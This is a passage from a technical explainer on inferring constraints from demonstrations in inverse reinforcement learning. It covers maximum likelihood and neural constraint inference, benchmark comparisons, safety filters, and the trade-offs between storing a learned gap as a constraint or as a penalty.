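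Removing actions may leave a state with none. Someone who knows the constraints would not enter such a state, so Scobee and Sastry also remove any action that is certain to lead there, and repeat this until nothing changes. A ban on hitting the tree therefore leaves the same paths as a ban that also covers the space just in front of it, where a collision is unavoidable. The two bans have the same likelihood, in line with what Qadri and colleagues found.

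Let Z(C) be the sum of exp(reward) over the paths that a constraint C leaves available. For N independent recorded paths, the likelihood is

P(record | C) = (product of exp(reward) over the recorded paths) / Z(C)^N

if C permits every recorded path, and zero if it excludes even one. Scobee and Sastry treat all the candidate constraints as equally plausible beforehand, so the most probable constraint is the one with the highest likelihood. The reward is known and the record is fixed, so the numerator is the same for every C that permits the record. The best constraint is therefore the one with the smallest Z(C).

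There is a more intuitive way to put this. Let Z be the sum with no added constraint, and let p be the probability, under the nominal model, that a person would take one of the paths that C removes. Those paths contribute pZ to the sum, so

Z(C) = (1 − p) Z

Z(C) is smallest when p is largest, so the best constraint removes as much probability as possible without excluding any recorded path. It rules out the behaviour that the learner most expected to see but never saw. Each recorded path then becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely.

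Suppose the commuter makes ten trips, seven by bus and three on foot, and the learner knows that w = 1.

| Constraint added | Z(C) | Nominal probability removed | Likelihood of the ten trips, compared with no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.11 | 0% | 1 |
| No walking | 10.11 | 9.0% | 0 |
| No bus | 8.39 | 24.5% | 0 |
| No car | 3.72 | 66.5% | About 57,000 |

Ruling out the car cuts the sum from 11.11 to 3.72, which makes each trip 2.99 times as likely. Ten trips together become 2.99^10, or about 57,000, times as likely. The learner's predictions then match the commuter's actual behavior.

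The figure of 57,000 only compares having no car with having a car and no objection to using it, so it is not overwhelming evidence that the commuter has no car. A strong enough dislike of driving, or very expensive parking, would explain the ten trips almost exactly as well. The method attributes the gap to a constraint because it assumes from the start that the reward is right.

### Adding constraints one at a time

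If the learner could remove any combination of states and actions, the highest likelihood would always come from banning everything that isn't in the record. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only bans on a single state, action or feature, and adding them one at a time. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates, for every candidate, the probability that a path would violate it, given the constraints added so far.
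2. It discards any candidate that a demonstration violates.
3. It picks the remaining candidate with the highest probability.
4. It adds that constraint if the improvement in fit is above a threshold, and otherwise stops.

For the first step, Scobee and Sastry modify a calculation from Ziebart and colleagues' method. The original calculates the expected number of visits to a state, so a path that crosses the same square three times is counted three times. The modified version counts that path once, because banning the square would remove the path only once.

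Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded paths and the model's predictions. Adding a constraint that removes a fraction p of the current probability reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p), the same formula that gave the learner's error when it included an unavailable option. Their main experiments use a threshold of 0.1, so a constraint has to remove more than 9.5% of the current probability. Ruling out the car reduces the divergence by 1.09, well above the threshold. Ruling out the slow detour on foot would reduce it by only 0.094, so the learner would leave the detour in the option set.

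The same thing happened in Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, where the agent travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly inferred constraints of all three types, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would hardly ever make that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. Missing the ban is mostly harmless for the same task, but a learner that used the inferred constraints to plan a trip to the top-left corner would treat that move as allowed.

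Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold that doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, because a threshold on the likelihood itself would become easier to pass as that number grew. But this also means that the threshold is no stricter when there is little data. There is a 39% chance that the commuter's first three trips are all by bus. Ruling out walking would then reduce the divergence by 0.31, enough for the algorithm to wrongly infer that the commuter can't walk. In the simulated grid, too, false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations.

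Choosing the best constraint at each step doesn't always produce the best combination, because two constraints may remove many of the same paths. Finding the best combination is a version of a well-known problem, maximum coverage, for which no fast exact method is known. Scobee and Sastry borrow a guarantee from it. After i rounds, the probability removed is at least

1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i

times the most that any i constraints could have removed. This comes to 100% for one constraint, 75% for two and 70% for three, and never falls below 63%.

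The guarantee applies to the probability removed, not to the likelihood, so it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the best pair of constraints would remove 99% of the probability, making each demonstration 100 times likelier. Only about 74% is guaranteed, which would make each one 3.9 times likelier. The guarantee also doesn't establish whether the constraints are real.

The formulas are exact only when actions have predictable results. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends the greedy method to actions with unpredictable results.

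### People walking round an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked to a fixed goal with an obstacle in the way. They divided the floor into squares one foot wide and considered only state constraints. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but these made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty squares. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, but at the risk of marking more empty squares too.

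In this experiment, Scobee and Sastry first learned the nominal reward by applying ordinary maximum entropy IRL to walks through the same space without the obstacle. They call this a baseline model, as opposed to a generic one, in which the designer assumes a simple goal such as reaching the destination quickly.

The baseline helps to separate constraints from preferences. If people disliked the middle of the room, perhaps because it was draughty, they would avoid it even without the obstacle. This preference would show up in the walks through empty space, so the learned reward could include it. A detour that appears only in the later walks must then have another cause. A generic reward would not include the preference, so the learner would attribute the avoidance to an obstacle.

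The commuter's baseline would be a record from a year when they certainly had a car. If they drove on 66.5% of trips that year and on none the next, a learner would have good reason to think that they no longer had one. But it would have to assume that the commuter's preferences had stayed the same, because someone who came to hate driving would leave the same record as someone who sold their car.

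The walking data probably came from *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018). Scobee and Sastry thank four of its authors for sharing data, and both experiments had 16 walkers. Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks in three settings. One had no obstacles, and another was identical except for a coffee spill that the walkers had to avoid.

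Fisac and colleagues used the walks to test a simulated drone that had to fly past the person safely. The drone's model of people didn't include the spill, so it predicted that they would walk straight to the goal. When someone swerved, the drone lowered its estimate of β, the parameter for how closely people follow the model, and its predictions became more uncertain. It could then react safely without identifying why the person had swerved. Scobee and Sastry's learner instead tries to infer the cause, so that it can predict that the next person will swerve too.

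If the obstacle was the coffee spill, people could still have walked through it and got their shoes wet, and might have done so in an emergency. The spill would then be closer to a penalty than to a constraint, unless the walkers were treating the instruction to avoid it as a rule. The baseline shows that something about the floor changed, but not whether people could no longer cross the middle or merely preferred not to.

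### Why one violation blocks a constraint

Suppose the commuter makes 1,000 trips and borrows a friend's car for one of them. Ruling out the car would make each of the other 999 trips 2.99 times as likely, but it would make the borrowed-car trip impossible, so the whole record would have zero likelihood. As *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) notes, this is worse than adding no constraint. The learner therefore keeps the car in the option set and, with w fixed at 1, still predicts that the commuter will drive on two out of three trips.

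The learner is especially likely to miss prohibitions, because people sometimes break rules. If a driver exceeds the speed limit even once in a year, the learner can't infer the limit. Measurement errors can have the same effect. In the walking experiment, the algorithm would have failed to mark an obstacle square if one person had clipped its edge, or if the cameras had wrongly recorded someone doing so.

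Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they propose to relax this requirement in future work. Until then, someone has to remove any demonstrations that violate the constraint, which is difficult without already knowing what it is.

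## How do these methods work in large and noisy environments, and how accurate are they?

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm checks a list of candidate constraints and discards any that a demonstration violates. In large environments, the list becomes far too long. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that researchers often use for tests, has 113 numbers in its state. Dividing each number into just two ranges would give 2¹¹³ (about 10³⁴) cells to check. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with a neural network that learns to recognise forbidden states and actions.

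### Training a network to recognise constraints

The network takes a state and an action and gives them a score ζ between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed and 0 means forbidden. The score of a whole path, ζ(path), is the product of the scores of its steps, so a single forbidden step brings it close to zero. In Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, a path is either possible or impossible. Anwar and colleagues put ζ(path) there instead. The reward is still known, and with β set to 1, they train the network to maximise

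average over the demonstrations of [reward(path) + log ζ(path)] − log Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward(path)) × ζ(path) over all paths. Allowing the demonstrated paths raises log ζ(path). Forbidding other paths lowers Z, especially if they have high rewards.

Summing over every path a robot could take to compute Z is infeasible, but training needs only the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network. Anwar and colleagues estimate the gradient by training an agent to maximise the reward under the current constraint and sampling its paths. The estimate is the average gradient of log ζ over the demonstrations minus the same average over the agent's paths. In effect, each update raises ζ where the demonstrator goes more often than the agent and lowers it where the agent goes more often.

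For the commuter without a car, suppose the learner knows that w = 1 and all three options start with the same ζ. The agent then drives on 66.5% of trips and the commuter on none, so the update lowers ζ for the car and raises it for the bus and for walking. The updates shrink toward zero as the car's score falls and the agent's trips come to match the commuter's.

Because the scores are graded, a single violation no longer blocks a constraint. If the commuter borrowed a car for one trip in 1,000, the best-fitting score for the car would be about 0.0005, with the other options at 1. (Multiplying by ζ has the same effect as adding log ζ to the reward, so an intermediate score works like a penalty.)

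Different scores can give the same likelihood. For example, halving all three of the commuter's scores changes none of the predictions. A flexible network could also forbid every path that was not demonstrated. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues subtract a sparsity term, δ × |1 − ζ(path)|, from the objective for every demonstrated and sampled path, where δ is a constant below 1. This pushes scores towards 1 unless lowering them improves the likelihood by more than the penalty.

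Training involves three nested optimisations:

1. The agent adjusts its policy to raise its reward. It also receives a bonus for entropy, which keeps it noisily rational, and pays λ times the amount by which its expected violations exceed a small limit.
2. The multiplier λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays within it.
3. Once the agent has adapted, the constraint network updates its scores, and the agent starts training again under the new constraint.

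The limit has to be slightly above zero because the network never outputs exactly 1, so every policy counts as violating the constraint a little.

Retraining the agent is slow, so Anwar and colleagues update the constraint several times using the same sampled paths. They reweight each step by its new ζ divided by its old ζ, and stop updating when the new constraint has moved too far from the one the agent trained under.

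They tested the method on Ant and Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot. Both robots earn reward for covering distance and can move backwards more easily than forwards, but a hidden constraint barred them from going more than 3 units behind the start. Agents trained with the method did as well as the demonstrator. So did agents from a comparison method that trains its network to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's behaviour and adds log ζ to the reward.

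Anwar and colleagues tested the constraints that the two methods had learned from Ant on two new agents: an Ant with two disabled legs and a different robot that earned reward for moving in a circle. With the constraint from their own method, the new agents again performed at expert level. With the comparison method's constraint, they committed no violations but earned less than agents that ignored constraints, which suggests that it forbade too much. This problem was not visible in the original scores. For the circling robot, Anwar and colleagues also restricted the network's input to position, so it did not have to learn which of Ant's 113 numbers mattered.

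### Random outcomes, soft limits and uncertainty

Anwar and colleagues' likelihood is exact only when actions have predictable results. Suppose half of all buses run late, and a bus trip is worth 1 if on time and −1 if late. A formula that weights whole trips by exp(reward) assumes, in effect, that the commuter can choose which buses run late. It makes on-time trips 7.4 times as likely as late ones, so it predicts that 88% of the commuter's buses will be on time.

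Maximum causal entropy avoids this by making each choice depend only on what the person could know at that moment. The commuter weighs the average value of taking the bus, and the timetable determines how often it is late. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* uses maximum causal entropy to infer constraints. It also allows for chance constraints, which limit the probability of a violation, because a person facing random outcomes may be unable to rule violations out. The learner infers which constraints apply and how much risk the demonstrator accepts.

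*Learning soft constraints from constrained expert demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for inferring soft constraints, which limit an average cost. The method looks for a cost function under which the demonstrator's average cost stays within a set limit, while agents that earn more reward exceed it. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists it among the methods that can handle continuous states and random transitions.

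All these methods return a single best estimate, which is risky when there is little data. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, for example, could wrongly infer that the commuter can't walk from just three bus trips in a row. Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar's *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* instead infers a probability distribution over constraints. If a Bayesian learner knew that there was no car and began with even odds on whether the commuter could walk, three bus trips would raise the probability that they can't walk to only 72%, and ten would raise it to 96%. The method can also learn from fragments of trajectories and from suboptimal demonstrations. Papadimitriou and colleagues' *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a version that infers constraints separately in different parts of an environment and then combines them.

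A learner that tracks where its estimates are uncertain can request more evidence there. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes a learner that chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration to make the demonstrator's route as informative as possible about the constraint.

Many of these methods are slow because they compute a new policy for every constraint they consider. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) avoids this by having a person sort demonstrations into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and indicate how far apart the groups are. To evaluate a candidate constraint, the learner only has to check whether the demonstrations' rewards under it match the ranking. The method gives each constraint its own penalty, so it can also learn that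 hitting a pedestrian is worse than hitting a tree branch. However, someone has to provide bad demonstrations as well as good ones.

### How the methods compare

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tests four methods on the same seven tasks. In five of them, a simulated robot must stay out of a region where it could earn more reward. In the other two, the learner drives a car through traffic reconstructed from recordings of German motorways. In one, the car must stay at or below 40 metres per second, and in the other it must keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

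Since nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers follow, Liu and colleagues chose the constraints themselves. They trained agents that knew the constraints and recorded their behaviour as demonstrations. They then trained a new agent under each inferred constraint and measured two things:

- **Violation rate** is the share of runs in which the agent breaks the true constraint.
- **Feasible reward** is the reward the agent collects before breaking it.

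The penalty method in the table adds log ζ to the reward. The classifier separates demonstrations from the agent's behaviour without using the maximum entropy likelihood. The maximum entropy method is from Anwar and colleagues. The variational method, which Liu and colleagues introduced, learns a distribution for each ζ instead of a single value. Each cell gives the violation rate followed by the feasible reward. The feasible reward is comparable only within a row.

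| Task | Penalty | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0%; 3,478 | 47%; 870 | 40%; 3,025 | 0%; 3,806 |
| Ant | 0%; 7,214 | 0%; 11,956 | 0%; 8,546 | 2%; 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 100%; 0.85 | 58%; 5.73 | 73%; 1.02 | 39%; 6.64 |
| Walker | 0%; 28 | 0%; 49 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93 |
| Swimmer | 42%; 578 | 84%; 142 | 88%; 64 | 59%; 191 |
| Motorway, speed | 14%; −19.1 | 33%; −0.3 | 31%; 1.0 | 24%; −0.9 |
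| Motorway, distance | 19%; −17.0 | 33%; 3.8 | 41%; 2.2 | 31%; 4.6 |

The variational method earned the most reward on four of the seven tasks, but it broke the speed limit in about a quarter of runs and the distance limit in almost a third. Its results also varied a lot between runs. On Walker, the standard deviation of its feasible reward was 94, about the same as the mean.

A low violation rate can be misleading if the reward is not considered too. The penalty method had the lowest violation rates on the motorway, but it also had by far the lowest rewards, and its car often left the road.

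Liu and colleagues then added random actions to the demonstrations, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of them contained a violation. As this share grew, agents broke the constraint more often and earned less. The penalty and classifier methods were affected most. The maximum entropy method was the most robust, though its performance also fell sharply at 80%.

Randomness in the environment was less of a problem. The methods generally got worse only when random disturbances to the robots' movements reached a standard deviation of about 0.1. Moderate noise even reduced violations for the classifier and maximum entropy methods, because it led them to infer stricter constraints.

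### Why safe behaviour doesn't prove that the constraint is right

Both benchmark measures evaluate the agent's behaviour, not the inferred constraint. Liu and colleagues compared the constraints directly on four small maps of 49 squares each. Most methods produced agents that behaved much like the demonstrator, but the inferred constraints differed considerably from the true ones and were usually too large, even for methods that included a term to keep them small.

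This is possible because forbidding a place that the agent would never visit doesn't change its behaviour. A learner might explain the commuter's trips by ruling out the car, or by ruling out anything faster than a bus. Both constraints predict today's trips equally well. If a tram with speed 1.5 opened, the ban on cars would predict that the commuter takes it on 55% of trips, and the speed limit would predict that they never take it.

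A wrong constraint, like an ambiguous reward, may be good enough if the aim is only imitation. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) train policies to comply with the constraints that demonstrations follow, and report that this works with several types of constraint at once.

The motorway results are also weak evidence of the rules real drivers follow. Liu and colleagues considered speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, but many of the recorded cars already exceeded these at the start. They also considered minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres, but even agents that knew about these constraints drove badly, often leaving the road to keep their distance. They finally chose limits that an agent could follow and that affected its reward.

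### Turning a learned constraint into a safety filter

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use inferred constraints to correct a controller that ignores safety. A control barrier function gives each state a number B, which is zero or more in the safe region. A safety filter uses it to restrict how quickly B can fall:

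rate of change of B + α(B) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B can fall quickly far inside the safe region, but it can't fall at all at the edge, where B = 0, so the system can't leave. When the original controller's action would break this condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

To train B, Yang and Sibai need examples of safe and unsafe states, but they have only safe demonstrations. So they train a constraint network to distinguish states the demonstrator visits from states the learner's own controller visits. They use this network to label states from new simulations as safe or unsafe, and train B on those labels. For comparison, they train a barrier function on the same kind of data with the true labels.

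| Task | Inferred labels: collisions; successes | True labels: collisions; successes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving point avoiding a circle | 0%; 80.6% | 0%; 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2%; 99.8% | 0.6%; 99.4% |
| Car avoiding a square | 1.8%; 97.6% | 0.3%; 99.6% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1%; 77.2% | 1.5%; 98.0% |

The inferred labels were nearly as good as the true ones on the simpler tasks but led to many more crashes with the quadrotor. These results came from training with a time-saving shortcut. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor crashed in 9.3% of runs, still about six times the rate with true labels. With two earlier methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations, it crashed in 66% and 75% of runs.

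The conditions were favourable because the demonstrator was a controller with a safety filter. The results depended heavily on the score at which a state counted as unsafe, which Yang and Sibai set separately for each task. In the first task, the network correctly marked the circle as unsafe, but it also marked distant areas with no demonstrations.

Qadri and colleagues showed that the learned constraint may also cover the space just in front of an obstacle. A safety filter for the same vehicle needs to block that space too.

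### Learning constraints without unsafe data

Many of these methods let an agent break the constraint while exploring during training. This is acceptable in a simulator but could be dangerous with a real robot. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by using the altered demonstrations described earlier. They learn a model of how the robot moves from the safe demonstrations, then use it to simulate 64 random variations on each of many 24-step stretches. The constraint network learns to forbid the variations that appear to get more reward than the demonstrator did.

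They also use the demonstrations to locate the constraint's boundary. If a small change to an action would have increased the reward, something must have stopped the demonstrator from making it, so the training favours constraints whose boundary lies at such points.

The simulated variations were a good guide to the hidden constraints. On five robot tasks, at least 92% of the variations the method selected contained a real violation. Some violations took time to develop. With Half-Cheetah, none of the selected variations broke the constraint at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last, because a change in leg movements takes time to affect the robot's position.

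The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which the final agents violated the constraint. The earlier method is the one from Zhang and colleagues' maze comparison.

| Robot and constraint | Earlier method | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
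| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Violations fell by 35% to 97%. Average reward also rose on the second and third tasks, while the others involved some trade-off between safety and reward. Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint entirely from safe data, but to train the final agents they used additional records that could include violations, after filtering out the steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe.

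They also tested how accurately they could recover a constraint when they knew its form and only one number was missing. In two of these tests, the robot's position had to stay above −3. From a single demonstration, they estimated the limit at −2.98 for Half-Cheetah but −2.05 for Ant, which would forbid almost a full unit of safe ground. The earlier method estimated −1.23 for Half-Cheetah, which forbids too much, and −3.99 for Ant, which forbids too little.

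In the maze comparison, where the form of the constraint was unknown, Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden for every method. The overlap scores therefore measure how well a method locates the forbidden region, but not whether it can determine the region's size.

They also planned routes through the inferred maps. In the hardest maze for the planner, which had a zigzag obstacle, 9.3% of the steps on these routes were in forbidden areas, compared with 20.9% for the earlier method. Even with the true map, the figure was 6.0%, because the controller cut across corners.

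## Does it matter whether a gap in behaviour is stored as a constraint or as a penalty?

When a person never takes some option, a learner can store the gap as a constraint, which removes the option, or as a penalty, which only lowers its reward. Either can reproduce the recorded behaviour, but the choice matters when the learner moves to a setting where the rewards, the options or the effects of actions are different.

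### How a limit becomes a price

If R(π) and C(π) are the expected discounted reward and cost of a policy π, the agent's problem in a CMDP is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ ε

The usual way to solve this is to charge the agent a price λ, which can't be negative, for each unit of cost above the limit:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − ε)

If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough penalty weight makes L as low as we like. If it stays within the limit, no penalty weight can bring L below R(π), and a weight of zero makes the two equal. So we can solve the original problem by finding how low the penalty weight can make L for each policy, then choosing the policy for which this value is highest.

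The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a proof that, for CMDPs, setting the penalty weight first and then choosing the policy gives the same answer. At the right weight, λ*, the term λ*ε is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the choice. This leaves R(π) − λ*C(π), the total of an ordinary reward, r − λ*c, collected step by step. The best policy under the limit is therefore also a best policy for r − λ*c with no limit.

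Suppose the commuter (still with w = 1) now owns a car, but has a parking permit that covers at most 10% of their trips. They drive on 10% of trips, take the bus on 65.8% and walk on 24.2%. A parking charge worth 2.88 units of reward would produce the same shares, so it would be impossible to tell from a record of these trips whether the commuter faced the permit limit or the charge.

Then a new road raises the car's speed from 2 to 3. With the permit, the commuter still drives on 10% of trips. With the charge, they drive on 23%, and the charge would have to rise to 3.88 to bring driving back to 10%. The required charge λ* depends on how much the commuter would gain from breaking the limit, so it changes whenever the rewards do.

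If the permit allowed no driving, no finite charge would match it exactly, because a noisily rational commuter always has some chance of picking any available option. For a perfectly rational commuter, any charge above 1 would prevent driving, since the car is worth 2 and the bus is worth 1.

### Replacing constraint inference with ordinary IRL

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the equivalence to remove one of the three nested optimisations in Anwar and colleagues' method, the one that sets the price. They start from a general form of the problem:

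max over c, max over λ, min over π of [J(demonstrator, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)]

J is a policy's expected total reward under a given reward function. The agent looks for the policy that maximises J under r − λc. The learner looks for a cost function c whose expected total is higher for the agent's policy than for the demonstrator's.

The multiplier λ and the cost function c appear only as the product λc. If the learner may choose any positive multiple of a cost function, it can absorb λ into c and set λ to 1. The problem is then IRL with part of the reward already known, and the learner only has to find c and subtract it from that known part.

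The condition excludes networks whose output is always between 0 and 1, such as the one Anwar and colleagues use. In their full proof that the problem is a case of IRL, Hugessen and colleagues also assume that rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features.

They tested two versions on the five robot tasks from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues. The basic version clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20, which technically breaks the condition. The improved version discourages costs on the demonstrated steps, which are assumed to be safe. It also estimates future rewards and future costs with separate networks, and periodically resets the last layer of the cost network so it can adapt as the learned cost changes.

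Hugessen and colleagues trained each version five times per task, for 5 million steps per run, and compared it with the benchmark's maximum entropy method. They summarised the results across tasks with four statistics, including the mean and the median. The improved version earned significantly more feasible reward on all four statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three. The advantage was less consistent on individual tasks. In three of the five tasks, at least one version earned clearly more reward with a similar violation rate, but in the other two the confidence intervals overlapped.

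A further test on Half-Cheetah used sets of demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% contained violations. Both methods kept violations near zero. The improved version earned more reward in all three cases, but the difference was significant only in the 20% case.

These results show that ordinary IRL can compete with constraint inference, but the improvement may not come from dropping the penalty weight, because the two methods also trained their agents with different reinforcement learning algorithms. When Hugessen and colleagues ran the maximum entropy method with their own algorithm, it did worse than the published version. They do not claim that IRL is always better.

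*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up by the same group, applies the method to small robot cars on model roads. The learner was given a reward for speed and had to infer from demonstrations that it should stay in the right-hand lane. On the larger of two simulated tracks, it spent nearly twice as much time in the lane as an agent trained on speed alone. An agent that inferred its whole reward from the demonstrations kept to the lane fairly well but hardly moved. The ICRL policy also made a few successful turns on a real track.

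All of these experiments use the learned cost for the task it came from. Even the real track copied the simulated one.

### When the penalty is too small

The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a simple example of what can go wrong elsewhere. Two paths lead to a goal. The shorter one passes through a particular state and earns 10, while the longer one avoids that state and earns 9. A demonstrator always takes the longer path. A learner could explain this with a constraint that forbids the state or with a penalty of 1 + η for entering it, for any positive η.

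In a new environment, the shorter path still earns 10, but the longer one earns only 9 − 2η. With η = 0.5, the choices are as follows:

| | Shorter path, with no penalty | Shorter path, with a penalty of 1.5 | Longer path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 10 | 8.5 | 9 |
| New environment | 10 | 8.5 | 8 |

The learner with the penalty now takes the shorter path and enters the state the demonstrator avoided. The learner with the constraint takes the longer path in both environments.

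The demonstrations show only that the penalty is greater than 1, because that is all the demonstrator gave up to avoid the state. A penalty of 1,000 would fit equally well and would almost always act like a constraint. But nothing would lead methods that favour small penalties, as Hugessen and colleagues' improved version does on the demonstrated steps, to such a large number.

The example doesn't show that the constraint is the right explanation. If the state were a toll road that cost the demonstrator 1.5, they would take it in the new environment, and the learner with the penalty would be correct.

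### What a penalty cannot express

In the shortest-path example, a larger penalty would have solved the problem. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves two results about cases where no penalty is enough.

Their first proposition is that, in some CMDPs, any reward function IRL could return has optimal policies that break the constraints. The proof uses one state and two actions, with limits that allow each action at most half the time. The only permitted policy chooses each action with probability one half. For that policy to be optimal without the limits, both actions must have the same reward. But then always choosing the same action is also optimal, and it breaks a limit.

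This happens because an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while the limits in a CMDP may require randomising. In the parking permit example, too, a perfectly rational commuter with the permit drives on 10% of trips and takes the bus on the rest. The matching charge of 1 makes the car and the bus equally good, so driving every day would also be optimal.

The second proposition is that a single penalty may be unable to explain behaviour in two tasks with the same constraints, even if the learner knows the reward for each task. Lindner and colleagues keep the two actions and their limits. Both actions earn 1 in the first task, while one earns 0 and the other earns 1 in the second. The demonstrator has to choose each action half of the time in both tasks. For that to be optimal, the penalty must be equal for both actions in the first task but larger by 1 for the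 action that earns 1 in the second, so no fixed penalty works for both tasks.

The first problem disappears in the two-action example if we assume the agent is noisily rational, because such an agent chooses equally good actions equally often. The second problem remains, since the charge equivalent to the same permit rose from 2.88 to 3.88 when the new road opened.

Lindner and colleagues also compared several forms of IRL with their own method, which builds a set of safe policies from demonstrations. On 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain squares, none of the IRL methods learned safe policies, not even one that was given the demonstrators' rewards. Their policies came closest to being safe when neither the goals nor the environment had changed.

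In a driving simulator, the learners saw cars turn left and right at a junction and then had to drive straight on. Crashes also lowered the IRL agents' reward, and the agents usually avoided them, but they often ignored speed limits and safe distances. They broke the constraints much more often on the new task than on the original ones, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers, so the results are evidence about the methods rather than about human driving.

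### Cheaper training or safer transfer?

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a learner gains and loses by storing a penalty instead of a constraint. It compares upper bounds on how many samples of the environment each approach needs for a given accuracy. Ignoring other constants, the bound for learning a constraint is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is about 11 for γ = 0.7, the value used in the paper's grid experiments, and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

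A learner that stores a constraint uses the extra samples to identify which untried actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's, and so must have broken a constraint. A learner that stores a penalty only has to make the demonstrator's actions score highest. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees for one sampling strategy, so the difference in sample requirements could be much smaller in practice.

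In return, a hard constraint transfers more safely. Yue and colleagues prove that if an action would break the constraint and increase the reward in both the old environment and the new one, a correctly inferred hard constraint still blocks it in the new one. They also give conditions under which a penalty fails to do so, and illustrate them with a small grid. The agent can reach a goal either directly through a forbidden square or by going around it. In the original environment, the goal is worth 10, γ is 0.7 and the learner has put a penalty of 3 on the forbidden square. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves have random results.

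| | Value of entering the forbidden square | Value of going around |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9 | 0.7 × 3.43 = 2.4 |
| New environment | −3 + 0.7 × 14 = 6.8 | 0.7 × 5.78 = 4.0 |

The penalty was large enough for the original goal but not for the new one.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on four larger grids. They raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. The penalties took fewer training rounds to learn but led to unsafe policies in all four grids, while the constraints led to safe policies that earned about as much as the demonstrator's. On Half-Cheetah, the team increased the rewards by 10% and added noise to the robot's observations, and the penalty again failed to prevent violations.

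Raising the reward at the goal is the kind of change most likely to make a penalty fail, so these tests don't show how often penalties fail in general. *ILCL* (2025), which infers constraints on the order of events, tests more broadly by applying the learned constraints to randomly generated environments, ten for one task and four for each of two others.

The guarantee for hard constraints doesn't extend to soft ones. In one of Yue and colleagues' examples, entering a square has a true cost of 1, and the limit is 0.8, ignoring discounting. A learner that estimates the cost at 0.85 correctly rules out a path through the square. In a new environment, the agent enters the square only 90% of the time when it tries to. The estimated cost of trying is now 0.765, which is within the limit, but the true cost is 0.9. Soft constraints still held up better than penalties when the reward changed. On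 one grid with a soft limit, the penalty became unsafe when the reward at the goal rose from 1.4 to 1.6, while the constraint remained safe up to 2, the highest value tested.

Hugessen and colleagues, however, say that their simpler training doesn't make constraints any less transferable. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Yue and colleagues carry over the penalty at its original size, while Hugessen and colleagues propose to use the learned cost as a constraint and find a new penalty weight in each environment. In the parking permit example, their method would learn the penalty of 2.88 per drive and use the commuter's average penalty of 0.288 per trip as the limit. The commuter would then still drive on 10% of trips on the new road.

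This requires the learned cost to be zero for everything the demonstrator is free to do. Hugessen and colleagues push it towards zero on the demonstrated steps, but IRL in general doesn't. IRL could also explain the demonstrator's longer path with a bonus for taking it, which wouldn't identify any forbidden state. Planning in the new environment also becomes a constrained problem again, so some of the work saved in training has to be done then.

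### Constraints that depend on the demonstrator's abilities

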